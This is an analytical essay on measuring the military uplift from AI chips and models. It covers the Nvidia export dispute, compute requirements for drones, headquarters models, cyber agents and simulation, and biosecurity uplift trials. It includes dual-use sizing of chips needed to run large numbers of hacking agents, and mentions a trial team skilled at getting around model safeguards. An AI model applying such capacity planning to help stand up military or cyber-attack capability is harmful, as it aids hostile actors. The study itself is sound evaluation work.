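# How to assess military uplift from general-purpose AI chips and models

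## What is military uplift, and what has to be shown to establish it?

Military uplift is how much more an armed force can do with a tool than without it. The concept applies to any equipment, but much of the current argument is about artificial intelligence because the strongest AI chips and models are dual-use, meaning that companies build and sell them for civilian work but armies and security services can use them too. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China largely on the ground that they would give China's military uplift. Companies that want to sell there reply that the uplift would be small or nonexistent.

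The best-known exchange concerns Nvidia, the American company that dominates advanced AI chip design. On 13 July 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN that Washington need not worry about China's military using Nvidia's products. "They simply can't rely on it," he said, because the United States could limit the supply (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia’s Huang Says China’s Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips*, 2025). He also said China already had "plenty of computing power" (Desmarais, *China doesn’t need NVIDIA chips for military power, CEO says*, 2025). Two days earlier, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren had written to him that the technology could enhance Chinese military and intelligence capabilities (Export Compliance Daily, *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip*, 2025). By December 2026, Warren was calling Huang's assurance a lie. She put Nvidia's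 sales to China at almost one million advanced chips and said that some of the buyers were Chinese military companies (Warren, *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing*, 2026).

These statements answer different questions. Huang predicted what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would choose to depend on, and added a claim about what it could manage without Nvidia. Banks and Warren wrote about what the chips could do in Chinese hands. Warren's later charge concerns who bought them, but the Pentagon has applied the label "Chinese military company" to large commercial firms such as Tencent, so a sale to one is not necessarily a sale to the PLA. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), a congressional panel on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, quoted Huang's assurance in a letter to the Commerce Department. He responded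 with a different kind of claim, that PLA institutions had reportedly begun to use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trains its models on Nvidia chips.

Most of these claims could be true at once. An army might keep American chips out of its missiles, have enough Chinese chips for most purposes, and still get better staff work from a model that a civilian firm trained on Nvidia hardware.

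### Outcome with access, less outcome without

For a named actor, a named task and a named period, uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = Y₁ − Y₀

Uplift is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the outcome an actor reaches with access to the tool and Y₀ is the outcome the same actor would reach without it. The outcome can be anything countable in principle, such as the share of ships that a staff identifies correctly in satellite images or the number of working drones that a factory delivers. Uplift is negative if the tool makes the outcome worse, for example by wasting people's time. The difference is undefined unless the actor, the task and the period are specified. "AI chips help China's military" and "China's military doesn't need them" both leave out the task and the period.

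Y₀ is the baseline, and it is rarely zero. An army that cannot get one chip uses older chips, a larger number of worse ones, ordinary software or more people. Much of the Nvidia dispute is about this term. Huang implied a high Y₀ when he said that China had plenty of computing power. Moolenaar implied a low one in 2025 when he argued, in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, that chips like the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, outperformed anything Chinese firms mass-produced. Neither remark gives a figure for uplift. A better chip does not necessarily produce a better outcome, since a buyer with enough money and electricity can sometimes compensate by using more of the weaker chips.

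"Without access" also needs a definition. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. If some of those computers reach the PLA, it will have Nvidia chips even if the US refuses to license further sales. An official deciding on that licence should compare the outcome with licensed sales to the outcome with only smuggled and rented chips. A historian could legitimately ask a different question, how much American chips have mattered altogether. They would exclude the smuggled and rented chips too, and would probably find a larger gap.

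Uplift is hard to establish in practice because a given unit either had the chips in a given year or did not. Assessors have to estimate what would have happened in the other case from a control group, a comparable unit or a judgement about substitutes.

Researchers usually report the gain as a difference in success rates, as a ratio between them, or as time or cost saved. The same result can look very different depending on which measure they choose. Suppose a military staff uses an AI system to find a usable flaw in a well-defended computer network and to sort a day of drone footage. The figures in this example are invented.

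| | Finding a network flaw | Sorting drone footage |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, without → with access | 2% → 6% | 60% → 80% |
| Hours per attempt, without → with access | 10 → 9 | 10 → 4 |
| Difference in success rate | 4 points | 20 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 3.0 | 1.33 |
| Hours saved per attempt | 1 | 6 |
| Hours spent per success | 500 → 150 | 16.7 → 5 |

The footage job gains five times as much as the network job when uplift is measured as the difference in success rates, but the network job looks more worrying when it is measured as the ratio, because its success rate has tripled. Dividing the hours per attempt by the success rate gives the staff hours needed for each success, which fall by 70 percent in both jobs. This assumes that the staff can keep trying and that a failure loses only time, though a failed intrusion may in fact alert the defender. The network result can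 accurately be reported as a tripling, which sounds alarming, or as a gain of four points, which sounds reassuring, so it helps to ask for the underlying rates. The right measure depends on the job. Effort per success matters most where a single success is enough, as in breaking into a network, while the difference in success rates is a better guide to total output for work that a staff repeats every day. Saving time on a step matters only if that step was holding up the rest, so taking an hour off the analysis changes very little if a commander takes a day to approve a target.

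### What the chips and models do, and how an army can reach them

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or H200, is a processor that performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. An AI model is stored as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the chip combines with the user's input, such as text, a photograph or a radar return. Training sets the weights. The computer works through an enormous number of examples, comparing the model's output with the desired one and adjusting the weights slightly each time. Running a finished model, called inference, computes an answer without changing the weights.

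Training takes far more computing than inference. According to Nvidia documents obtained by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, which Nvidia made for China under earlier export limits. That is about 58 days on 2,000 chips, or about 40 years on a single server with eight. Yet one server with eight H200s has enough memory to hold and run a model of that size, so an army with a few chips can use a model that someone else trained, even if it could never have trained the model itself. The distinction also affects Chinese policy. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026), a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites reporting that Chinese officials have told domestic laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference, while they consider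 allowing H200s for advanced research and development.

Access to a finished model depends on how its developer releases it. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the model's answers. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download such an open-weight model, run it on private machines and train it further on private data without the developer seeing. A military laboratory could download and run a model just as the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike did when it tested DeepSeek's R1.

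Civilian and military AI share these inputs because the arithmetic is the same. A program that has learned to find lorries in photographs mainly needs different photographs to find tanks, and a language model that summarises insurance claims can also summarise intercepted messages. Besides chips, an army must add military data, secure networks, links to sensors and weapons, and officers who know when to distrust the output. Bresnick judges that fusing sensor feeds, running and training large language models, and supporting command decisions all require advanced computing power, while several computer vision applications do not.

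A military can benefit from American technology by at least five routes:

- It can buy the chips, directly, through a distributor or from smugglers.
- It can rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, possibly in a third country; Senator Tim Scott spoke of reports that Chinese developers do this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, in the hearing that Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, published.
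- It can adopt a model that a civilian company in its own country trained on US chips.
- It can download an open-weight model from any country, the United States included, without dealing with the developer.
- It can distil a stronger model, which means training a model of its own on the stronger one's answers and so copying part of its ability.

The routes overlap (DeepSeek's models are also open-weight), and each can partly replace another, so closing one may have less effect than its level of use suggests. Export rules also cover some routes more fully than others. The Commerce Department's H200 rule forbids licensees to transfer the chips to prohibited users, such as the military, or to give those users remote access. A permitted buyer that trains a model on the chips and publishes the weights would not obviously break either ban. Moolenaar asked the department for guidance that would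 prevent this kind of access.

### From a purchase to an effect on an opponent

A claim that such access strengthens a military against its opponents needs five things to be true, each resting on the one before.

1. Acquisition: the military, or someone working for it, gets the chips, the computing time or the model. Sales records, procurement notices, customs data and smuggling prosecutions bear on this.
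2. Use: it applies them to a military task. The evidence is in contracts that name the workload, technical papers and the testimony of people involved.
3. Better performance: it does that task better than it would have done with its substitutes. Only a comparison can establish this, ideally a trial with and without the tool.
4. A fielded system: ordinary units receive the result, train with it and depend on it. Deliveries, budgets and exercises are the places to look.
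5. An effect on an opponent: the other side loses time, concealment, equipment or freedom of action. War games and exercises give some indication, and combat gives more.

For a surveillance service the people at the far end may be a country's own citizens, but the earlier links are the same.

Public evidence is most plentiful for acquisition, because purchases leave paperwork, while armies keep test results and deployments secret. Commentators therefore rely on purchase records, and can claim more than those records show. *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips* (Tian, Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2026) asserts that smuggled American chips are "already strengthening" the Chinese Communist Party's military power. It supports this with purchase records, including one for two H200 chips that went to Northwestern Polytechnical University, an institution with military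 links. That record is decent evidence of a gap in export controls, but weak evidence of what the university does with the chips and no evidence of how any PLA unit performs. The article also cites an allegation by US prosecutors that at least $510 million in servers went to China within a few weeks in 2025. That quantity could matter a great deal, but the allegation doesn't establish whether the army ever had access to the servers.

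Evidence of use can be overstated in the same way. The PLA institutions in Moolenaar's letter include military hospitals and mobilisation planning units. A better-run hospital has some military value, but it is weak evidence of better targeting or command. Bresnick draws on a study of thousands of PLA procurement documents, which include requests for drone swarms, target recognition and decision support. Many are for comparatively small sums on short timelines, and he takes this to mean that the PLA wants to find out quickly and cheaply which technologies work. If he is right, much of the activity is experimental and still some way from producing fielded systems. Statements about a whole class of goods are weaker evidence still. A Senate Banking Committee letter on H200 sales quotes a government description of advanced chips as "integral to modern military applications". That may well be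 true, but it does not establish whether the PLA, which has its own substitutes, would do worse without those chips.

Denials of uplift can fail in the same way. Disproving uplift is logically easier than proving it, because one missing step is enough, but a step has to be missing on every route to military use. Huang's point about reliance, if it is right, gives the PLA a reason not to build Nvidia chips into systems that must work in a war. It is much less of a reason not to rent computing time for research, and no reason not to use downloaded weights, which Washington cannot recall. Bresnick sees no indication that US companies are supplying the PLA, but he adds that third-party distributors probably are.

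Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain. An analyst who is 80 percent confident of each link, given the links before it, should be only about 33 percent confident of all five (0.8 to the fifth power). Officials can refuse an export without proof of every link, because they must decide before the resulting weapons exist and a one-in-three chance of serious harm can justify a refusal. That level of confidence supports the claim Banks and Warren made in 2025, that the chips could strengthen the PLA, but the claim that they already have requires more evidence.

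Uplift also differs from military advantage, which is a gain relative to the other side and so depends on how the opponent responds. Suppose AI raises the share of submarines that a navy detects from 30 to 50 percent. The opponent then adds decoys and quieter boats, which cut the rate to 30 percent with AI and 15 percent without it. AI still provides 15 points of uplift, but the navy detects no more submarines than it did at the start. Bresnick recommends this kind of response when he urges the US military to harden its forces against AI-enabled sensing. In *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, Gregory Allen, who worked on AI weapons at the Pentagon, explains to Martin and Al-Waheidi (2026) how American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority. His claim is about advantage, so it depends as much on how American forces respond as on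 what the PLA gains.

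## How much computing power do military uses of AI need?

Military AI can run on a single small chip in a drone, while training a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) takes a data centre with 100,000 or more large chips. This range matters to the dispute over chip exports because limiting how many chips a country may buy has little effect on a job that needs only eight.

The number of chips is only a rough guide to computing power. An H100 can perform about a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) operations a second on 16-bit numbers (numbers stored as 16 binary digits), but only while data keeps arriving. Depending on the job, the limit may be the processor's speed, the size of the chip's memory, or how quickly data moves between the processor, that memory and other chips.

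### Drones and sensor data

A drone that finds its own targets runs a small neural network on each frame from its camera and passes the result to the flight controls. The network has to run on board if an enemy can jam the radio link. A small drone cannot power an H100, which draws up to 700 watts, so it carries a low-power chip closer to those in phones and cameras. Training the network beforehand usually takes no more than one server or a small cluster. Coordinating a swarm adds route planning and radio traffic, most of which also needs little computation. Bresnick's remark that several computer vision applications do not need advanced chips applies most clearly to these drones.

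Searching satellite images uses the same kind of network on far more pixels. A large commercial object detector takes about 250 billion operations to search a tile of 640 by 640 pixels. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a square kilometre contains about 27 tiles and needs about 7 trillion operations. One H100 running at a tenth of its top speed would search about 14 square kilometres a second, or 1.2 million a day, roughly the area of South Africa. A military would probably run out of fresh images before it ran out of computing power. The network can run in a data centre, or on the satellite or aircraft if the link to the ground is slow.

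Combining feeds from many sensors is harder because the computer has to continuously match radar tracks, intercepted signals and images that arrive at different times and conflict. Bresnick lists this among the tasks that require advanced computing but doesn't say how much they need. A regional headquarters might need anything from one server to a cluster, depending on how many sensors it monitors.

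### Language models at headquarters

In decision support, a language model summarises reports, answers officers' questions and drafts plans. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and for each token the chip has to read through the model's weights. They therefore need to fit in the chips' own fast memory:

memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

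A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes (GB) at 16-bit precision. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts that to 35 GB, usually with a modest loss of accuracy. The chips also need working memory for the text in progress. An allowance of a fifth brings the totals to 168 GB and 42 GB, though long documents or many simultaneous users would require more. With the memory sizes that GMI Cloud, a company that rents out chips, lists for three Nvidia products, a military unit would need:

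| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed at 16-bit | Chips needed at 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3 | 1 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 2 | 1 |
| B200 | about 192 GB | 1 | 1 |

In practice the unit would probably use four H100s rather than three, because the usual software splits a model evenly across two, four or eight chips. That is still only half of a standard eight-chip server. The chips are also fast enough. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so it can read 35 GB of weights about 95 times a second. That gives a single user up to 95 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads. Huawei's Ascend 910C would be only slightly slower, since it reads 3.2 terabytes a second according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*.

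Adapting a model to military data can take more computing power than running it. Retraining every weight by the standard method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer also stores corrections and running averages for each one. For 70 billion parameters that is 1,120 GB, the memory of fourteen H100s. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) reports that a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 for research with models of 70 and 32 billion parameters. Sixteen would be ample for running both models and just about enough for retraining the larger one.

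Supplying a whole army with a chatbot would also take few chips. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, or about 8,000 per chip. At that rate, two million soldiers and staff who used the chatbot as much as civilians do would need about 250 chips. A system that reads every intercepted message around the clock would need many more, because its workload depends on the number of messages, not the number of officers. Still, hundreds or thousands of chips are a small part of a national supply.

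Armies have another reason to run models on their own machines. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that the US Defense Department could run open-weight models locally without certifying an outside developer for access to secure systems. The same would be true of the PLA.

### Cyber operations

In cyber operations, a language model works as an agent. It reads code, identifies a possible flaw, runs a test, looks at the result and tries again, perhaps for days. The model runs in a data centre, even if the intrusion takes place on somebody else's network. One server can run enough agents to be useful, but an attacker can use far more agents than a headquarters could use chatbots, because the agents can try many targets and approaches at once.

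In *Jensen Huang*, a 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand. Assuming an eight-chip server runs 100 agents at a time, though this depends heavily on the model, a thousand agents need 80 chips and a million need 80,000. A million agents would use nearly all of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates to have the computing power of 81,000 H100s.

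A thousand times as many agents would find fewer than a thousand times as many flaws, because many would search the same code and find the same flaws. Defenders also adapt. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* agrees with Patel about the numbers but expects a lead in cyber tools to be short-lived, because militaries can isolate their networks and hardwire their communications. Cyber is still the clearest case in which a security service could use a very large amount of computing power just to run a model.

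### Physics simulation

Engineers simulate an aircraft, a missile or an explosion by dividing space into small cells and calculating how the contents of each cell change from one instant to the next. A simple airflow problem fits on one server, while the largest jobs fill a supercomputer. The US uses the El Capitan supercomputer, which performs 1.742 exaflops (1.742 × 10¹⁸ operations a second), to maintain its nuclear weapons without test explosions (Department of Energy, *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan*). It has 45,056 processors and can draw 34.8 megawatts (Lockwood, *El Capitan*).

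Most of this work is not AI, and it needs more precise arithmetic. Language models can use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. Simulations repeat their calculations over many time steps, and small rounding errors can build up until the answer is useless, so engineers generally use 64-bit numbers. Nvidia has been giving up 64-bit speed to make room for AI. The H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, according to *Nvidia and fp64?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, gives about 40 trillion for the B200 and only 1.3 trillion for the newer B300. The B300 is therefore far worse than either older chip for simulations that rely on the chip's own 64-bit circuits.

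Programmers can get around this by combining many 8-bit multiplications to reproduce a 64-bit one. Matsuoka, who directs Japan's main supercomputing centre, calculates that the method could lift the B300 to about 135 trillion operations a second on suitable problems. That figure is a modelled ceiling, and he finds that one common operation, the three-dimensional Fourier transform, still runs about five to seven times slower than the chip's memory would allow. In April 2026 PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, reported the first quantum chemistry calculation using this emulated arithmetic to reach the accuracy chemists need. Lockwood, in *Ozaki scheme*, reports that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, is less keen on the method because it takes up extra memory.

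Memory often limits how fast simulations run. ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings* reports that El Capitan reached 17.41 petaflops (17.41 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) on a test that resembles ordinary scientific work. That is about 1 percent of its headline speed. A chip's AI rating is therefore a poor guide to how much the chip would help a weapons designer.

### Training a frontier model

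Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The headquarters would use four H100s for its 70-billion-parameter model. Eight H100s, running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, would need about 5,000 years to do as many operations as the Grok 4 run.

Newer runs are probably larger. One estimate, in the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI*, is that training Anthropic's Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations, roughly what 200,000 H100s could do in three months. Anthropic has not published a figure, so this estimate rests on guesses about its data centres. The upward trend is clearer. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the same trend in the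 number of chips used to train a single model, from about 25,000 for GPT-4 to possibly millions by 2030.

Training also needs the fastest connections between chips. Thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange updates to it, so a slow network delays them all. No army needs to train models this way on a weapon or at a headquarters, and there is little sign that the PLA does so at all. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, rather than the Chinese government, develop China's most capable models.

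### Small and large quantities

These differences lead people to opposite conclusions about export controls. One conclusion is that most military tasks need so few chips that limits on sales volume cannot keep the PLA from getting enough. IAPS expects the American rule of January 2026 to allow sales of up to about 890,000 H200s to China. Sixteen chips are 0.002 percent of that. A much lower cap would still leave plenty for the PLA, and smugglers could supply sixteen chips even under a complete ban.

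The other conclusion starts from a finding by CSET, Bresnick's research centre at Georgetown, that the PLA often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which also buy American-designed chips. If the PLA uses whatever the best civilian laboratory produces, its access to AI depends on that laboratory's computing power rather than its own, so the amount that matters would be the whole country's.

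| Workload | Typical scale | Where it runs | Likely effect of a cap on national chip volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone control | One small chip per drone | On the weapon | Almost none |
| Satellite and sensor analysis | One server to a cluster | Data centre, satellite or aircraft | Small, perhaps more for fusing many live feeds |
| Decision support | One server to a few hundred chips | Headquarters or data centre | Small for running a model, possibly large for how good the model is |
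| Cyber operations | One server to a large data centre | Data centre | Fewer agents, and weaker ones |
| Physics simulation | One server to a supercomputer | Computing centre | Small, since 64-bit speed and memory matter more |
| Frontier training | 100,000 chips or more | Large data centre | Large |

Drones, image search and most simulation support the first conclusion, and frontier training supports the second. Decision support and cyber operations support both, because they use few chips to run a model that took a large number to train. For these two uses, a cap on chip volume could delay the arrival of a better model but could not stop a military unit from running the models it already has.

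The first conclusion is sound, but it doesn't establish how valuable those tasks are. It is also evidence against the chip itself as a source of uplift. If one server can do a job, an older or slower server usually can too, so the American chip adds little over the baseline, even where the model running on it adds a lot.

The second conclusion depends on how much extra chips improve the best Chinese model, and estimates of this are shaky. IAPS says exports at the cap of 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline, which implies a baseline of at most about 360,000 H200s. ChinaTalk estimates China's total stock at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the exports would add about a third to that stock. The IAPS baseline makes more sense as one year's new supply than as everything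 China has. IAPS also calculates that 280,000 H200s would have put DeepSeek level with xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in March 2026. By November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the Horinger site at 7 percent of Colossus 2, which makes Colossus 2 equal to well over a million H100s, more than even the full 890,000 H200s could match.

A country's total computing power may be the wrong measure. CSIS argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough computing in one laboratory, and it judged that China could already match a training run on 100,000 chips. Huang told Patel that China could make up for weaker chips by linking four or ten times as many, since it has energy to spare. ChinaTalk replies that a larger number of weaker chips must send more data over the network, which is much slower than a chip's own memory. Huang's argument is stronger for running models of moderate size,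 where each server can work alone, while ChinaTalk's is stronger for training the largest models.

Analysts also disagree about whether a delay is worthwhile. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that a blockade of top-end chips made sense if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was a few years away and only those chips could produce it. On that view, a delay of some months in ordinary staff software matters much less.

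### Would existing supercomputers be enough?

Huang has also argued that China's military can do without American chips because Chinese engineers have already built so many supercomputers, in remarks to CNN quoted in Briefly's *Nvidia CEO*. China had 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023, according to Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*. His argument is strong for physics simulation, because supercomputers are built for 64-bit arithmetic, which the newest AI chips do badly without emulation. Much useful simulation also needs little computing power by modern standards. In 1997, American law required companies to report certain sales of computers that could perform more than two billion operations a second. Nvidia's H20 can perform 296 trillion, according to Domino Theory's *Remember the JH-7*.

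The reply is weaker for language models. A supercomputer whose processors have fast memory can run a language model for a headquarters on a tiny part of the machine. On a processor with a tenth of the H100's memory speed, the 4-bit model in the example above would produce fewer than ten tokens a second for a single user. One officer could tolerate that speed, but it would be far too slow for thousands of cyber agents.

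Supercomputers do worst at frontier training. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops on a test that allows lower-precision arithmetic. Running nothing else at that speed, it would need nearly a year to match the arithmetic in Grok 4's training. Horinger, an AI data centre built with Chinese chips, would need about six months if it sustained 40 percent of its 16-bit speed, which is optimistic for a cluster that size. For frontier training, Huang's argument gets some support from Horinger but not from the supercomputers.

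Some military uses of AI stop benefiting from more computing at some point, but others may not. When Patel pressed Huang about cyberattacks, Huang said that China had enough computing for the feared uses: "they've already reached that threshold and beyond." Patel answered that there was no threshold and that any additional computing helps. *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* agrees with Patel, but this goes too far, because an image-analysis unit that has searched every picture it receives gains little from another thousand chips. For this work there is a threshold, and China is probably well past it. A threshold is much less plausible for cyber agents, which can always take on more targets, and for frontier training. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, a data centre that could complete one year's largest training run could complete only a fifth of the next year's in the same time.

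## What do biosecurity studies teach about measuring uplift?

Researchers have measured the uplift from AI models most carefully in biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous organisms. In these trials, some volunteers plan or carry out biological work with a language model and others attempt the same work without one. Although none of the trials tested an army, they are the best examples of how to estimate Y₁ − Y₀, the outcome with access minus the outcome without it, and of how people misread the estimate.

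Uplift studies began in biosecurity largely because AI companies had to decide which models were safe to release. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a biological attack could spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper materials and equipment have removed some of the obstacles to carrying one out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also found that every leading developer's safety framework mentioned biological risk. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared several of these frameworks in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Most of the frameworks include an uplift criterion, which is whether a model would significantly help a non-expert towards a weapon.

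Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers also test models alone on sets of questions. Epoch AI found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice sets about biological risk. Scores on these sets therefore no longer distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, and the tests don't involve a user. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, points out that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was still unclear whether o3 could help a novice do laboratory work that they could not have done without it.

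Few AI companies have measured uplift in trials with people. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. OpenAI had published one in January 2024, so the count presumably covered only newer models.

### How a trial works

Researchers first decide whose uplift to measure, and most have chosen novices. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, generally required at least one college course in a relevant science and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in it. They reasoned that people with no training could not act on a model's advice, and that experts are not newly enabled by a model. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants.

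Researchers then randomly choose which participants get the model. This makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, including in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them is due to either luck or the model.

Biosecurity uplift studies usually give both groups internet access but give the model only to the treatment group. Keeping AI away from the control group takes some effort, because search engines now show AI summaries above their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial, blocked chatbots, AI summaries, email and messaging apps for its control group, yet four of the 76 control participants still admitted to occasional use of AI. Such use raises the baseline and makes the uplift look smaller than it is.

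Researchers cannot ethically let volunteers make a weapon, so they choose a substitute task. It may be difficult questions, a written plan or practical work with safe materials. All three leave out parts of making a real weapon, such as buying supplies without attracting attention and persisting for months after failures.

Experts usually score the results without knowing who had the model. Gupta and colleagues had staff remove phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans before two technical and two operational experts graded each one. Blinding is imperfect because text written with a model often has a recognisable style and tends to be longer. OpenAI suspected that participants with the model scored higher for completeness partly because a model writes down details that a person finds but leaves out.

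Finally, researchers need to specify how large an effect would have to be to change a decision, preferably before they see the data. Statistical significance alone doesn't show that an effect is meaningful. A result is conventionally significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the tool had no effect, is below 0.05. Because this probability depends on the size of the trial, a trivial gain can be significant in a huge trial, while a small trial can miss a dangerous one.

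*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support. The first well-known trial, from the think tank RAND, produced a slightly negative estimate.

### The early null results

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND experiment in which twelve teams of three played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Eight specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the two scores so that only plans that did well on both got a high overall score.

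Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and plans written without one averaged 3.52. The difference of −0.22 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not assist with planning a biological attack.

The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −1.2 to +0.8. The results are therefore compatible with the model making plans noticeably better or noticeably worse. Only four plans came from teams without a model, and the teams differed a great deal. RAND ran three extra teams on one scenario, all with a model. One, made up of people skilled at getting around models' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen, while another, with little knowledge of biology or AI, scored 1.25. RAND attributed the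 high score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature, though that team also started late and had a lighter review. An average effect of half a point is very hard to detect when two teams with a model can differ by four points.

OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people at student level, and gave GPT-4 to half of each group. Participants answered five research questions in sessions of up to five hours. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than the students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

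OpenAI drew a less confident conclusion than RAND did. It said that GPT-4 might help experts get information about biological threats, that its sample could detect only very large effects, and that it didn't know how large a gain would matter. When it treated 8 out of 10 as a worrying score, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it on almost all the questions, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

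Walsh (2024) rightly argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither trial should count as conclusive. A null result is good evidence of safety only if the trial would probably have detected a harmful effect, and neither trial was large enough for that.

Task difficulty can also hide an effect. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people on basic procedures and saw no uplift. The people with only the internet did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help. The largest laboratory trial had the opposite problem, because its tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed.

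### Written plans and laboratory work

By 2025, trials that tested written plans were finding larger effects. In its May 2025 technical report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had internet access, scored 25 percent on average (±13 points). The group using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63 percent (±13 points), which was 38 points higher than the control group's score and 2.53 times as high. Every participant's plan still contained a critical failure.

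Anthropic's analysis had put acceptable risk at 2.8 times or less and significant additional risk at 5 times or more. The result was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out a serious risk and released the model with stricter protections. The upper threshold was impossible to reach because the control group scored 25 percent, and even a perfect score is only 4 times that. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a difference between scores, since the largest possible gain was 0.75. Thresholds therefore have to take into account how well the control group actually scores.

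Novices also gained a lot on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave 57 novices questions and programming problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that access to models made novices "4.16× more accurate", with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

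That figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, so the ratio of success rates was closer to 3.5. The gain is large on either measure, but the novices still got most answers wrong. Only ten people answered all the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without, so the sample of people was small even though there were many answers.

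Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts who had the internet but no AI. Novices with models did better on three of the four sets that allowed this comparison. This is weak evidence that the novices had become more capable than experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On most sets, the best model alone beat the novices using models. This suggests that uplift could increase without better models, as users learn when to trust the answers.

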